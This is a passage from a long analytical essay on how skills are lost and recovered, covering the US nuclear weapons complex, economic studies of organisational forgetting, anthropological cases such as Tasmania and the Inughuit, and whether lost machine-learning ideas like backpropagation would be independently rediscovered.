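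Outside experts disagreed. Ritchie cites a 2021 study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which found that the test teams had dispersed long ago and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, thought the whole process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". Needing to reinvent a skill is almost exactly the definition of uninvention, and it happened within a generation to a skill that official policy was supposed to protect.

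### Knowledge between specialties

In 2007, Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, argued that weapons knowledge is spread across many specialties, rather than held by one small group of designers, and depends on the transactional knowledge that links them. His account helps explain why weapons knowledge lasted better than the skill of testing.

A nuclear test shows what he meant. Designers specified the device, machinists built it, drillers and crane operators put it in the ground, other physicists recorded the explosion, and radiochemists analysed the debris. McNamara was sure that no single person had ever understood the whole operation. Each group needed to know what to ask the others and how far to trust their answers, which people learn by doing the job together. When testing stopped, the groups lost this shared work, though the wider weapons complex still had to maintain the stockpile.

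Sims therefore expected knowledge to change more than to vanish. Inspecting ageing weapons, which the laboratories call surveillance, became a skill of its own after testing stopped. Designers who had never seen a test could still learn how plutonium and explosives behave after thirty years in a warhead. That knowledge had mattered less when newer models regularly replaced old ones.

Sims conceded that closing the laboratories and plants entirely would uninvent the weapons within a generation or two, which is close to MacKenzie's guess. His disagreement with MacKenzie and Spinardi is over whether ending tests is enough while all other work continues, and experience since 1992 supports Sims. Preserving the capability still took deliberate effort. In later work with Christopher Henke, Sims described stewardship as continuing repair of the weapons complex and stressed how much labour went into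 keeping the warheads roughly as they were.

### Fogbank

Kidder's plan assumed that factories could keep making exact copies of old parts. Fogbank shows that they may struggle to do so. It is a classified material used in the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. American plants made it in the 1980s. In the early 1990s the government ended production and dismantled the facility, but it later decided to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

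According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the laboratories and plants, knew in advance that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make Fogbank. It planned to build a new plant early, to try out the process in an existing pilot plant in the meantime, and to consider a substitute. The new plant opened about a year late, after an unrealistic construction schedule and disagreements about safety rules. The NNSA did not use the pilot plant as planned, and it developed a substitute only at a late stage. The first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008, and the NNSA spent $69 million on the production problems.

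Officials and commentators disagreed about the cause. GAO wrote that the NNSA had lost the knowledge because it had kept few records and almost all the experienced staff had left. The NNSA denied this in answers published in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It said it had never lost the recipe, but admitted that the departure of the people who built the first plant had made it harder to build another. In a separate commentary, the Center argued that the audit was evidence of bad management, not of missing expertise.

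Bad management clearly made the delay worse, but there would have been much less to manage if the old plant and its staff had still been there. The technical cause also makes the argument over the recipe less important. Los Alamos later traced the problem to an impurity that the finished material needed. The older cleaning methods had left some of it in one of the ingredients, but modern methods removed it. The original workers had not known the impurity mattered, so they could not have written that down or taught it to anyone.

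The NNSA said the production problems began in the 2007 financial year, and it had been making Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008. Solving the problems therefore took at most about a year and a half, not counting the time needed to build the plant. The staff had working laboratories, plenty of money and old warheads containing the original material. A country that had closed its whole weapons complex would have none of these advantages.

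### Plutonium pits

Pits, the plutonium cores of a warhead's first stage, have taken far longer. During the later Cold War, the United States made them at Rocky Flats in Colorado. The plant closed permanently in 1992, and the physicist Roy Schwitters notes that Los Alamos has since partially rebuilt its capabilities. Ritchie reports an official estimate from the 1990s that moving the work elsewhere would take at least twelve years.

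Los Alamos did learn to make pits again. It produced about thirty for the W88, another submarine warhead, between 2007 and 2011 before stopping. In October 2024 the NNSA announced that the laboratory had completed the first stockpile-quality pit for a new warhead, the W87-1. Livermore director Kim Budil notes in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How Is The U.S. Modernizing The Nuclear Tip Of The Spear?* that the country has not attempted a newly manufactured warhead and delivery system for decades.

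Large-scale production is still some way off. In November 2025 Budil wrote in *From Stewardship to Transformation* (ed. Roberts, 2025) that the complex had restarted pit production but still had to expand its rate and scale significantly. A month earlier Scheber (2025) urged the government to speed up work towards an operational capability at Los Alamos and on a second site at Savannah River in South Carolina. The official goal is 80 pits a year, and in 2023 government auditors identified at least $18 billion to $24 billion in likely costs. For comparison, the Cold War complex made more than 7,000 weapons a year in 1959 and 1960.

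Lost skill explains only part of this. For much of the period, the government did not need many new pits. The arsenal was shrinking, money was going to clean up contaminated sites, and a planned large new plant was never built. The W88 pits suggest that a well-equipped laboratory could relearn how to make pits within about fifteen years of the closure. But it did not have a factory with the trained shifts, suppliers and approved safety procedures to make them by the dozen.

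Budil wants the complex to update its weapons in small, regular steps so that important production lines never stand idle for long and workers stay proficient.

### Can the knowledge itself deter?

Jonathan Schell, an American writer on disarmament, argued in *The Abolition* (1984) that a country might not need to keep its nuclear weapons if it can rebuild them. He accepted that nobody could erase the knowledge of how to make them, and thought this knowledge could help to keep the peace. Countries could abolish their arsenals and still deter one another, because any country that cheated or attacked would know that its victims could rearm. Strategists call this weaponless or virtual deterrence.

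Christopher Ford replied, in a 2010 paper that Foreign Policy In Focus quotes at length, that knowledge of weapons design comes in many levels, some much harder to recover than others. He did not claim that the knowledge would disappear. A warhead for a ballistic missile has to be small, survive the flight and separate from its booster precisely. Experts told him that if nobody in the workforce had ever built or tested the current American designs, it might scarcely be possible to rebuild them quickly and reliably. A threat to rearm is not much use in a crisis if the work would take years.

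The two men's underlying disagreement was about how quickly a country could rebuild nuclear weapons and how good those weapons would be. The record since 1992 supports Ford on modern warheads, because the United States needed years to recover single materials and parts even with its laboratories open. But a frightened country would work harder than the NNSA did in peacetime, and it might settle for a heavy, simple bomb delivered by aircraft. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that designing such a bomb would not take long. The time needed to rearm would then depend mostly on whether the country still had plutonium or enriched uranium.

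Slow relearning is a problem for Schell's scheme, but it makes disarmament more likely to last. Foreign Policy In Focus drew that conclusion from Ford's paper, although Ford had raised the difficulty of relearning as an objection.

### Taking apart a whole system

Ritchie takes the more hopeful view. He borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline and applies it to the four elements of a weapons complex: materials, competencies, institutions and meanings. In weak decline, a country stops making or using a technology, but the elements survive and people can reconnect them fairly easily. In strong decline, the elements themselves have decayed, so the factories and the people who knew how to run them are gone.

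His main example is the United States in the 1990s, where he finds all four weakening at once. The collapse of the Soviet Union had removed the main reason for the arsenal. The Pentagon cut senior nuclear posts, and ambitious officers looked for other careers. The laboratories lost experienced staff. Rocky Flats closed, and in 1994 safety violations shut down the processing of uranium parts at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee for several years. Some critics thought the government was shrinking the complex on purpose and called it "erosion by design". Congress ordered a series of inquiries into the loss of expertise, and the government funded stewardship partly to stop the decline.

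Ritchie concludes from this that a weapons complex does not last by itself, and that it would deteriorate faster if a government had decided to disarm. He is especially doubtful that a disarmed country could keep a complex on standby, as weaponless deterrence requires. The United States could not maintain its readiness to test even while it kept thousands of warheads and a large budget. A country that had renounced the weapons would have less money for the task and less reason to recruit good people for it.

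The same history can support a less hopeful conclusion, because the decline stopped once American leaders decided that it mattered. Political will may therefore be a better guide to the future than the state of the factories. Ritchie accepts much of this. He thinks a state determined to rearm, whatever the time and cost, could probably do so, and he calls his analysis speculative because no established nuclear power has yet disarmed. He therefore emphasizes the meanings people attach to nuclear weapons. If people came to regard these weapons as they now regard slavery or chemical warfare, a government would find it much harder to begin rebuilding them.

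Disarmament would also need its own institutions, and he points to the American programmes that helped secure or dismantle parts of the Soviet complex after 1991. They paid for the destruction of missiles, turned uranium from warheads into reactor fuel, and found civilian work for weapons scientists. The jobs were meant to stop the scientists selling their skills abroad, but civilian technical work can also preserve some of those skills.

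A civilian nuclear industry presents a larger version of the same problem. Ritchie therefore extends his scale of irreversibility beyond closing weapons plants to limiting or even eliminating nuclear fuel production and power reactors. He does not claim that lasting disarmament would require this, and he notes that it would conflict with the right to peaceful nuclear energy in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

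## How fast do organisations and societies lose a skill?

The history of the weapons complex shows that some skills fade faster than others, but it provides few rates. Economists have tried to measure the rate of organisational forgetting in shipyards, aircraft plants and ambulance companies. Organisational forgetting is the loss of productivity when a workforce stops or slows its work. It can be measured in these organisations because they record how much work goes into each ship or aircraft, or how long each emergency takes.

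### A stock of experience that drains away

In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20 per cent each time a factory doubled the total number it had built. This is the classic learning curve. It treats experience as everything the factory has ever made, so experience can only grow. The standard model of forgetting adds a drain:

**experience this month = λ × experience last month + new output**

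λ (lambda) is the share of experience that the organisation keeps from one month to the next. If λ is 1, the organisation loses no experience and the equation reduces to Wright's rule.

Suppose a yard has a stock of experience worth 100 ships and then stops building. If λ is 0.95, the stock falls to 95 after one month and about 54 after a year. If λ is 0.75, it falls to 75 after one month and about 3 after a year. Half the experience is gone after about thirteen months in the first case and about ten weeks in the second.

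A yard can also lose experience while it is still building ships. At a steady rate of production, its stock of experience levels off at the monthly output divided by (1 − λ), the point where new output just replaces what is lost. A yard that builds two ships a month with a λ of 0.95 therefore never has more than 40 ships' worth of experience, even if it has built hundreds. If it slows to one ship a month, the stock gradually falls to 20.

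### Ships, aircraft and ambulances

The best-known estimates come from the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built by the thousand to a nearly standard design during the Second World War. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) compared the yards' output with their labour and past production. They estimated that about 75% of the knowledge a yard had gained from building ships carried over to the next month (λ ≈ 0.75). At that rate, a yard that closed for a year would have lost nearly all of that knowledge.

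Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records in the National Archives to account for changes in what each yard was building. He found much slower forgetting, and possibly none. When a yard switches to a more complicated ship, each one takes more hours to build, so productivity measured only by the number of ships falls, which can look like forgetting. Errors in the output figures can mislead in the same way, because they distort both measured productivity and the measure of experience used to explain it.

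Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) uses unusually good data on a single product, the Lockheed L-1011 airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984 and gave Benkard the labour hours for each aircraft. Forgetting is hard to detect when output is steady, as it tends to be for military aircraft, because slow learning then looks much like fast learning with some forgetting. Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year, so Benkard could distinguish the two.

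The labour needed for each aircraft fell steeply at first. The 112th took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth of what the first took. Then air travel slumped, production slowed, and the hours for each aircraft began to rise. They kept rising even after orders recovered, and reached a second peak with the 181st aircraft in March 1980. Wright's rule cannot produce a rise like this, but the forgetting model fitted it well, with a λ of about 0.95 or 0.96. At those rates, between 55 and 61 per cent of the experience would remain after a year without production.

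The higher figure allows for a new version of the aircraft, with a shorter fuselage. Benkard estimated that experience building one version was only about 70 per cent as useful for building the other, so the first aircraft of the new version took about 25 per cent more labour than another of the old version would have. Ignoring this difference made some of the extra labour look like the result of forgetting.

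Staff turnover probably explains much of the rest. Lockheed often could not rehire the workers it had laid off. Its union contract also let a senior worker who lost a post take a junior worker's job. The junior worker could then displace someone else, so a single change could move as many as ten people. Many of those who stayed therefore had to learn new jobs.

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, thought that Benkard had overestimated forgetting because he lacked data on other disruptions. Two of them had been economists at McDonnell Douglas, a rival manufacturer. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, says they could explain the costs of that company's MD-80 airliner by strikes, parts shortages, and airlines' demands for spares from unfinished aircraft. They also found that costs at both companies rose only slightly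 around strikes and soon returned to normal.

The missing data on parts are a fair objection to Benkard's estimate. The strikes are weaker evidence. Strikers come back, and supervisors kept the lines going in the meantime, so the strikes show little about what a company loses when its workers leave for good.

David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used records of individual workers to separate the experience lost when workers leave from the experience lost when the skills of those who stay fade. They traced each paramedic's experience through about 613,000 emergency runs by ambulance crews in Mississippi, and measured how long crews took to get injured patients to hospital. The companies kept about 70 per cent of their experience from one quarter to the next, or about 25 per cent over a year. They kept about 77 per cent a quarter of the experience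 of paramedics who stayed, but only about 37 per cent of the experience of those who had left. When a novice replaced an average paramedic, turnover accounted for about 62 per cent of the forgetting. Earlier studies could only include overall rates of hiring and leaving, which don't distinguish losing a veteran from losing a beginner.

| Study | What the workers did | Share kept each month | Share left after a year without new experience |
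|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues | Built Liberty ships | About 0.75 | About 3% |
| Thompson | Built Liberty ships | Much higher, perhaps 1 | Much more, perhaps all |
| Benkard | Built L-1011 airliners | 0.95 to 0.96 | 55% to 61% |
| David and Brachet | Treated and transported injured patients | About 0.89 (0.70 a quarter) | About 24% |

The rates in the table differ too much for any one of them to be applied to another industry. Thompson's result is the most important reason for caution, because most of the estimated forgetting disappeared when better records of the same shipyards were used.

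Individuals also forget some skills faster than others. Bailey (1989), in *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, paid people to learn to assemble and dismantle a mechanical apparatus and had them return up to 114 days later. He distinguished "procedural" tasks, such as operating a computer, where forgetting may be considerable, from tasks of "continuous control", such as riding a bicycle, where it may be negligible. A tacit skill such as cycling may therefore last for years without practice, while a sequence of steps fades sooner but is much easier to write down.

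### Working more slowly is not the same as being unable to work

All these studies measure how much labour or time a task takes. In Benkard's model, doubling the stock of experience cuts the hours for each aircraft by about 36 per cent. If a factory stood idle for a year and kept 61 per cent of its experience, the next aircraft would take a little over a third more labour than before. Even if Lockheed had forgotten everything it had learned on the production line, it would only have returned to where it was when it built its first L-1011, which took six times as many hours as the best one.

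The company could build its first aircraft because it had drawings, tools, suppliers and engineers who understood the design. The forgetting equation does not account for the loss of these, which can stop production altogether, as happened for a time with Fogbank. The estimates therefore describe the early part of a decline, when an organisation has become worse at something it can still do.

A company that loses workers can hire others who learned the trade elsewhere. A whole society can recover a skill this way only if it is in contact with other societies that have kept it.

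### When there are fewer people to learn

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that a society can lose complex skills simply because too few people are learning them. In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most fall short because the skill is hard and they misunderstand parts of it. Occasionally a learner does better than the teacher, through luck or a useful mistake, and the next generation copies that learner instead. A small group is less likely to include such a learner.

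Henrich used two numbers to describe a skill. The first, α, is how far a typical copy falls below the original, and is larger for harder skills. The second, β, is how widely the copies vary. If *N* people are learning, the average change in skill from one generation to the next is:

**change = −α + β × (0.577 + ln *N*)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which grows very slowly with *N*. The skill improves only if the second term is larger than the first, so every skill has a minimum number of learners, and the minimum rises steeply with difficulty. Maintaining the skill takes about 600 learners if α is seven times β, and about 4,500 if α is nine times β.

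The model also gives a rate of loss. With 4,000 learners, a skill that needs 4,500 to sustain it declines by only about 0.13β per generation, so it would take nearly eight generations, or about two centuries, to fall by β. With only 40 learners, the decline would be more than thirty times as fast. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured α and β for a real craft over many generations, but they show why people in a population slightly too small to sustain a skill may not notice its decline.

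Henrich's main example was Tasmania. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and perhaps 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Their toolkit was much simpler than those of Aboriginal peoples on the mainland, with no bone tools, fishing nets or spear-throwers. Bone points are found in the older layers of Tasmanian sites, but they become rarer and disappear by about 3,000 years ago. Fish bones also become very scarce after about 3,800 years ago. Henrich concluded that isolation had left the Tasmanians with too few learners to maintain their most difficult skills.

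Critics doubt that the Tasmanians lost these skills by accident. The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that hunter-gatherers tend to have elaborate tools where the food supply is risky, and that the Tasmanians' simpler tools may have been adequate for where they lived. Others have suggested that they gave up fish because seals and shellfish were more worth the effort. Archaeologists can trace the disappearance of bone points and fish bones, but some of the other tools the Tasmanians lacked may never have reached Tasmania.

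Krist Vaesen and colleagues, in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), criticised Henrich's model itself. They argued that people in small-scale societies learn many skills from their parents rather than from the best craftsman in the whole population. If so, population size matters less than Henrich assumed.

Comparisons between societies have given mixed evidence on whether larger populations have more complex tools. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared the fishing tools of ten island societies in Oceania and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complex ones. Mark Collard and colleagues (2005) found no such effect among hunter-gatherers, whose toolkits varied with the riskiness of their environment. In a laboratory experiment by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014), people learned an image-editing task in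 a chain of ten "generations". Those who could learn from five predecessors became far more skilled than those who could learn from only one.

The experiment supports Henrich's mechanism, at least for a task that takes minutes to learn. But it does not show that the mechanism operated in Tasmania, where choice and a changing environment could have produced the same remains.

The Inughuit of north-west Greenland are a clearer case, described by Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich in *The Cultural Niche* (2011). In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older and more knowledgeable people in this small, isolated group. The survivors stopped making kayaks, bows and arrows, and the pronged spears used for fishing. The group went without these tools for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in the early 1860s and taught them the skills again. Heavy sea ice may have made kayaks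 less useful in the meantime, but the Inughuit took up all these tools once they had teachers.

Some of the oldest survivors must have remembered seeing a kayak, but knowing that people could build one was not enough for them to build one themselves. The skill was lost in a single epidemic, whereas the Tasmanian changes took thousands of years.

### Did Japan forget the gun?

Tokugawa Japan is a popular example of a society that abandoned an important technology. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. Noel Perrin, in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), argued that Japan then gave them up. After the Tokugawa shoguns united the country in the early seventeenth century, they brought the leading gunsmiths under central control and ordered fewer and fewer guns. Perrin attributed this partly to the samurai's attachment to the sword,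 and took the story as evidence that a society can choose to give up a technology.

Later historians have disputed how far Japan gave up guns. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) described guns as common farm tools, which villagers used to protect crops from boar and deer. Lords also kept guns in armouries, and samurai continued to practise with them. On this view, the Japanese stopped using guns in battle mainly because there were hardly any battles. After the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38, Japan had no large conflict for two centuries.

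On either account, the Japanese did not forget how to make guns. Smiths passed the craft on, and around 1819 one of them, Kunitomo Ikkansai, built an air gun after studying a Dutch example. Japan therefore gave up guns only partly, if at all. But it fell behind, because European gunmakers had spent two centuries improving their weapons. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese leaders began buying and copying modern guns, and both sides used imported rifles in the civil war of 1868.

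### What real losses have in common

Demand is the main difference between the Japanese case and a true loss. Japan had little demand for guns in war, but farmers and lords still wanted some, which kept enough smiths in work to train successors. When nobody wants a product, its makers stop practising and young people have no reason to learn. The loss may then go unnoticed, because nobody is trying to use the skill. Strong demand can lead people to fund a recovery, as it did with Fogbank, but the Inughuit went without bows even though they had good reason to want them for hunting caribou.

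The Inughuit also had very few people with the relevant skills, so one epidemic could kill them all. A craft's survival depends more on how many people have mastered its hardest part than on how many practise it. Secrecy can produce the same weakness in a large society. The Byzantine Empire had millions of subjects, but it let only a small circle know the recipe for Greek fire, an incendiary weapon it used at sea. Historians still do not know exactly what it was.

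Isolation makes these losses last. The Inughuit went without kayaks for forty years, failed to recover the skill on their own, and regained it only when they met people who still built them. The Tasmanians had no such neighbours for thousands of years. A company that has lost a skill is rarely this isolated, since it can usually hire someone who still has it.

Written records reduce the risk of losing a skill only if the people who made them knew what mattered. Smiths in the Middle East and India once forged Damascus steel blades, famous for their wavy surface patterns, but the craft had died out by the nineteenth century. In the 1990s the metallurgist John Verhoeven and the bladesmith Alfred Pendray reproduced the pattern and found that it depended on tiny amounts of impurities in the steel, especially vanadium. Verhoeven suggested that the smiths' ore had changed, their old methods had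 stopped working, and they had given up without training successors. No smith could have recorded the need for vanadium, which chemists did not identify until the nineteenth century. Verhoeven and Pendray could recover the method because they had surviving blades from museums to analyse and scientific instruments that the original smiths lacked.

One of these conditions alone rarely destroys a skill. American weapons designers have gone without nuclear tests since 1992, but they have had records, colleagues and a government willing to pay them. The Inughuit had few expert kayak-makers, no written instructions and no neighbours to ask, so they lost the skill when those experts died.

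## If the key ideas of machine learning were lost, would they be found again?

The Inughuit lived for forty years without kayaks and did not reinvent them. Scientists, however, often reach the same result without knowing of each other's work, which historians call multiple discovery. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at evolution by natural selection. An idea that several people have found on their own does not depend on any one person or record, so if every copy were destroyed, the idea might be lost only until somebody found it again.

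Ideas are among the most widely copied parts of AI capability, and nobody has a realistic plan for erasing them from the world's textbooks. It still matters how quickly people would rediscover them, because that speed limits the effect any loss of records could have.

### Merton's claim

In 1961, the American sociologist Robert Merton, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", and that discoveries made only once need a special explanation. He had studied 264 cases. He thought many discoveries have a single name attached because the other people working on the problem stopped when they heard that someone had solved it.

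One of his examples comes close to an idea really being lost. Henry Cavendish, a reclusive eighteenth-century British scientist, left much of his work on electricity unpublished. By 1773 he had worked out how the force between electric charges weakens with distance, and in 1781 he found the relation between voltage and current. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the first result about twelve years later, in 1785, and Georg Ohm published the second forty-six years later, in 1827. Neither had Cavendish's notes, which came out only in 1879.

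Merton (1963) qualified his claim in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, writing that if the number of scientists working on a problem fell far enough, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. Nobody can tell how many scientists are needed to make a solution likely within a given time, because historians know who solved a problem but rarely know how many others tried and failed.

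### Counting the discoverers

In the early 1960s the historian Derek de Solla Price offered a simple model of how multiples arise. Imagine blindfolded people reaching into a tree for apples. Some apples attract one hand, some attract two or three, and some attract none. If each hand lands at random, the numbers follow a Poisson distribution:

**share of discoveries with *k* discoverers = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!**

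Here μ is the average number of discoverers per possible discovery. In Merton's collection, 179 discoveries had two discoverers and 51 had three, which implies a μ of about 0.85. The table compares the rest of his cases with the model's predictions at that value.

| Number of discoverers | Merton's cases | Poisson model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 179 (fitted) |
| 3 | 51 | 51 (fitted) |
| 4 | 17 | 11 |
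| 5 or more | 17 | 2 |

The psychologist Dean Simonton, whose own list reached 1,434 cases, argued that the Poisson pattern was evidence of chance more than of inevitability. If possible discoveries had an average of 0.85 discoverers each (μ = 0.85), about 43 per cent would have none. But the Poisson model predicts far too few cases with many discoverers.

In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found the same excess in Merton's list, Simonton's list, 880 cases from a database of protein structures, and a collection of their own. In all four, a few discoveries have many more discoverers than random hits would produce. Li and colleagues reject the Poisson model but think Merton was right that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions.

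We would expect a long tail if some problems attract far more people than others. The tail does not show that discoveries in general are inevitable, because these lists leave out discoveries that only one person made. Their compilers were also more likely to notice a discovery with nine claimants than one with two.

For their own collection, Li and colleagues used the disruption index, which compares how later papers cite a paper and its references:

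**D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)**

Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. If 80 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 100 cite only the references, D is 0.3. Li and colleagues interpret a high D as a sign that the paper has displaced its most-cited reference. They selected 12,564 highly cited papers with a D above 0.2 and counted papers that had displaced the same reference as multiple discoveries.

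This does not measure independence, because two papers can displace the same predecessor even if the author of the second had read the first. Li and colleagues say that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the double helix of DNA independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson had seen one of Franklin's X-ray photographs before he and Crick built their model.

The index can also miss independent discoveries. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, give the example of two teams that announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, in November 1974. Their papers cite each other, so anyone who later cited both seems to be citing a paper together with its reference. Those two citations lower one paper's D from 0.80 to −0.64.

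### How often would someone else have got there?

A better approach is to take all the research in a field and ask how much of it had a second discoverer. Clancy reviews several attempts in *How common is independent discovery?* A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that rivals publish first on about 2.5 per cent of projects. A nearly complete record of research on protein structures gives 2.9 per cent. For American patents the figure is about 0.02 per cent.

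Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long an idea would stay missing. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is *p* each year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is (1 − *p*)^20. At 2 to 3 per cent a year, that chance is 54 to 67 per cent, so most ideas would still be missing after two decades. At 10 per cent a year, it is only 12 per cent.

Clancy uses the higher rate to illustrate what might be true of ideas that researchers can see will matter, since these attract more people. In the protein data, the busiest group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. He concludes that the main trunk of scientific knowledge has a lot of redundancy and the smaller branches have little. The most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

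Political divisions have provided a rough test of whether separated researchers find the same ideas. During the First World War, scientists cited work from the enemy side 85 per cent less than before, and the two sides' research topics drifted apart. In the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. When contact resumed, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet colleagues had worked extensively on a kind of problem that had baffled him for 20 years. Two large and capable communities had not found all the same things at the same time.

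### Backpropagation

The importance of backpropagation, which is used to train nearly all modern neural networks, was not obvious at first. Improving a network requires calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the error. Changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network would take billions of runs for a single training step in a modern model. Backpropagation instead starts from the error and works backwards through the network, applying the chain rule of calculus at each stage. One backward pass gives the effect of changing each weight and takes roughly as much computation as a few ordinary runs.

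Engineers who calculated flight paths, including Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson, were using a similar backward calculation by the early 1960s. At least five people later arrived at the general method or its use in neural networks.

| Who | When | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|---|
| Seppo Linnainmaa | 1970 | A Finnish master's thesis on how rounding errors build up in long calculations, with no mention of neural networks |
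| Paul Werbos | 1974 | A Harvard doctoral thesis on forecasting in the social sciences; he published its use for neural networks in the early 1980s |
| David Parker | 1982, with a fuller report in 1985 | Work on machines that learn |
| David Rumelhart, joined by Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams | Early 1980s, published in 1986 | A search for a way to train the inner layers of a network |
| Yann LeCun | 1985 | Doctoral research in Paris on the same problem |

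Linnainmaa and Werbos were working on different problems, and there is no sign that Werbos knew of Linnainmaa's thesis. Rumelhart and his co-authors acknowledged that Parker and LeCun had also discovered backpropagation independently. But these three later discoveries are weaker evidence that the idea was inevitable, because they all came from a revival of interest in neural networks. All of these researchers also had calculus and digital computers, so their work shows how readily people with those tools find the idea, but not how long it would take without them.

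Backpropagation took sixteen years to become widely known after Linnainmaa's thesis, partly because few people thought such a method worth looking for. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved that the simplest neural networks had severe limits, and they doubted that adding layers would help. Backpropagation could have trained networks with several layers, but most researchers did not know that such training was feasible.

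Backpropagation alone was not enough for neural networks to take over image recognition. They did so only in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton used it to train one on 1.2 million labelled pictures with two graphics cards. The method was known in 1986, but nobody then had that much data or computing power.

### Discoveries a few weeks apart

Once machine learning became a crowded field, independent discoveries of the same idea came much closer together. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, in Amsterdam, posted their paper on the variational autoencoder on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra, at DeepMind in London, posted essentially the same method 27 days later. Kingma and Welling wrote in a later version of their paper that the London team had worked independently.

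A variational autoencoder learns to compress data into a few random quantities and to rebuild the data from them. Backpropagation cannot pass through a random draw, so both teams drew the random number separately and then had the network shift and stretch it. That way, the network's own part of the calculation was not random. The teams shared a great deal of background, including backpropagation, earlier autoencoders and an established branch of statistics, so only this last step was independent.

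The same is true of two image-recognition networks from 2014. *Position* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) cites GoogLeNet, from a team led by Google, and VGG, from Oxford, as similar methods developed independently and in parallel. Both teams entered that year's ImageNet competition with much deeper networks than earlier winners had used. Both knew how well Krizhevsky's network had done two years before, and greater depth was an obvious next step.

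These examples suggest that if one team had dropped out, another would have taken the same step within weeks. They do not show how long it would take to recover all the earlier steps if everyone lost them at once.

Researchers sometimes disagree about whether two ideas are the same. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in Montreal introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and a second tries to tell it from real data. Jürgen Schmidhuber argues that this is a special case of a scheme he published in 1990, in which one network earned a reward when its actions led to results that a second could not predict. Goodfellow and his colleagues compared their method with a related one that Schmidhuber published soon after the 1990 scheme, and argued that the two were different. Olli Niemitalo had also sketched a similar idea in a 2010 blog post but never built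 it.

People found the idea several times over more than twenty years if we accept Schmidhuber's broad description, but it was new in 2014 under Goodfellow's narrower one. Lists of multiple discoveries depend on many such judgments, and a broader definition of "the same idea" always makes them longer. The broad definition may be more relevant to someone trying to recover a lost capability, since a different method that does the same job would be good enough.

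### Is simultaneous discovery rarer in AI?

One large study suggests that cases like the variational autoencoder are unusual. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, examined 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. A program gave each paper a list of numbers that reflected which later papers built on it. Huang then looked for papers from the same year with very similar numbers. This similarity might mean that later researchers used the papers for the same purpose.

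This produced 483,809 pairs, or 482,850 after excluding those with a shared author. Requiring each paper to have at least three citations from other ICLR papers cut the total to 334, and 162 of those pairs had both papers in a recognised topic. Only 4 of the 162 pairs shared a topic. Huang concludes that simultaneous discovery is much rarer in AI than in physics, where Kim and colleagues had used the same method. Kim's team checked 80 highly cited physics papers from their closest pairs and found that 34 were independent simultaneous discoveries. Another 30 came from authors who had spread one discovery over several papers.

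Nearly all of the fall from 483,809 to 162 came from the citation requirement, so it is less striking than it looks. The requirement excludes papers that hardly anyone has cited, for which the method gives meaningless matches. Two of the closest matches overall were on unrelated subjects. The comparison with physics is rough, since Kim and colleagues hand-checked only papers with more than 300 citations.

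The study is also limited by covering only one conference. The two variational autoencoder papers appeared at different conferences, as did the GoogLeNet and VGG papers, so the study would have missed both pairs even if it had covered those years.

Huang attributes the low number mainly to preprints, early versions of papers that AI researchers post months before a conference. A team close to the same result reads the preprint, cites it and moves on to the next step. In a slower field, the two teams would have made the discovery in parallel. Huang also suggests that some similar papers had only aimed at the same benchmark, and that in a fast-moving field one paper may quickly get the credit.

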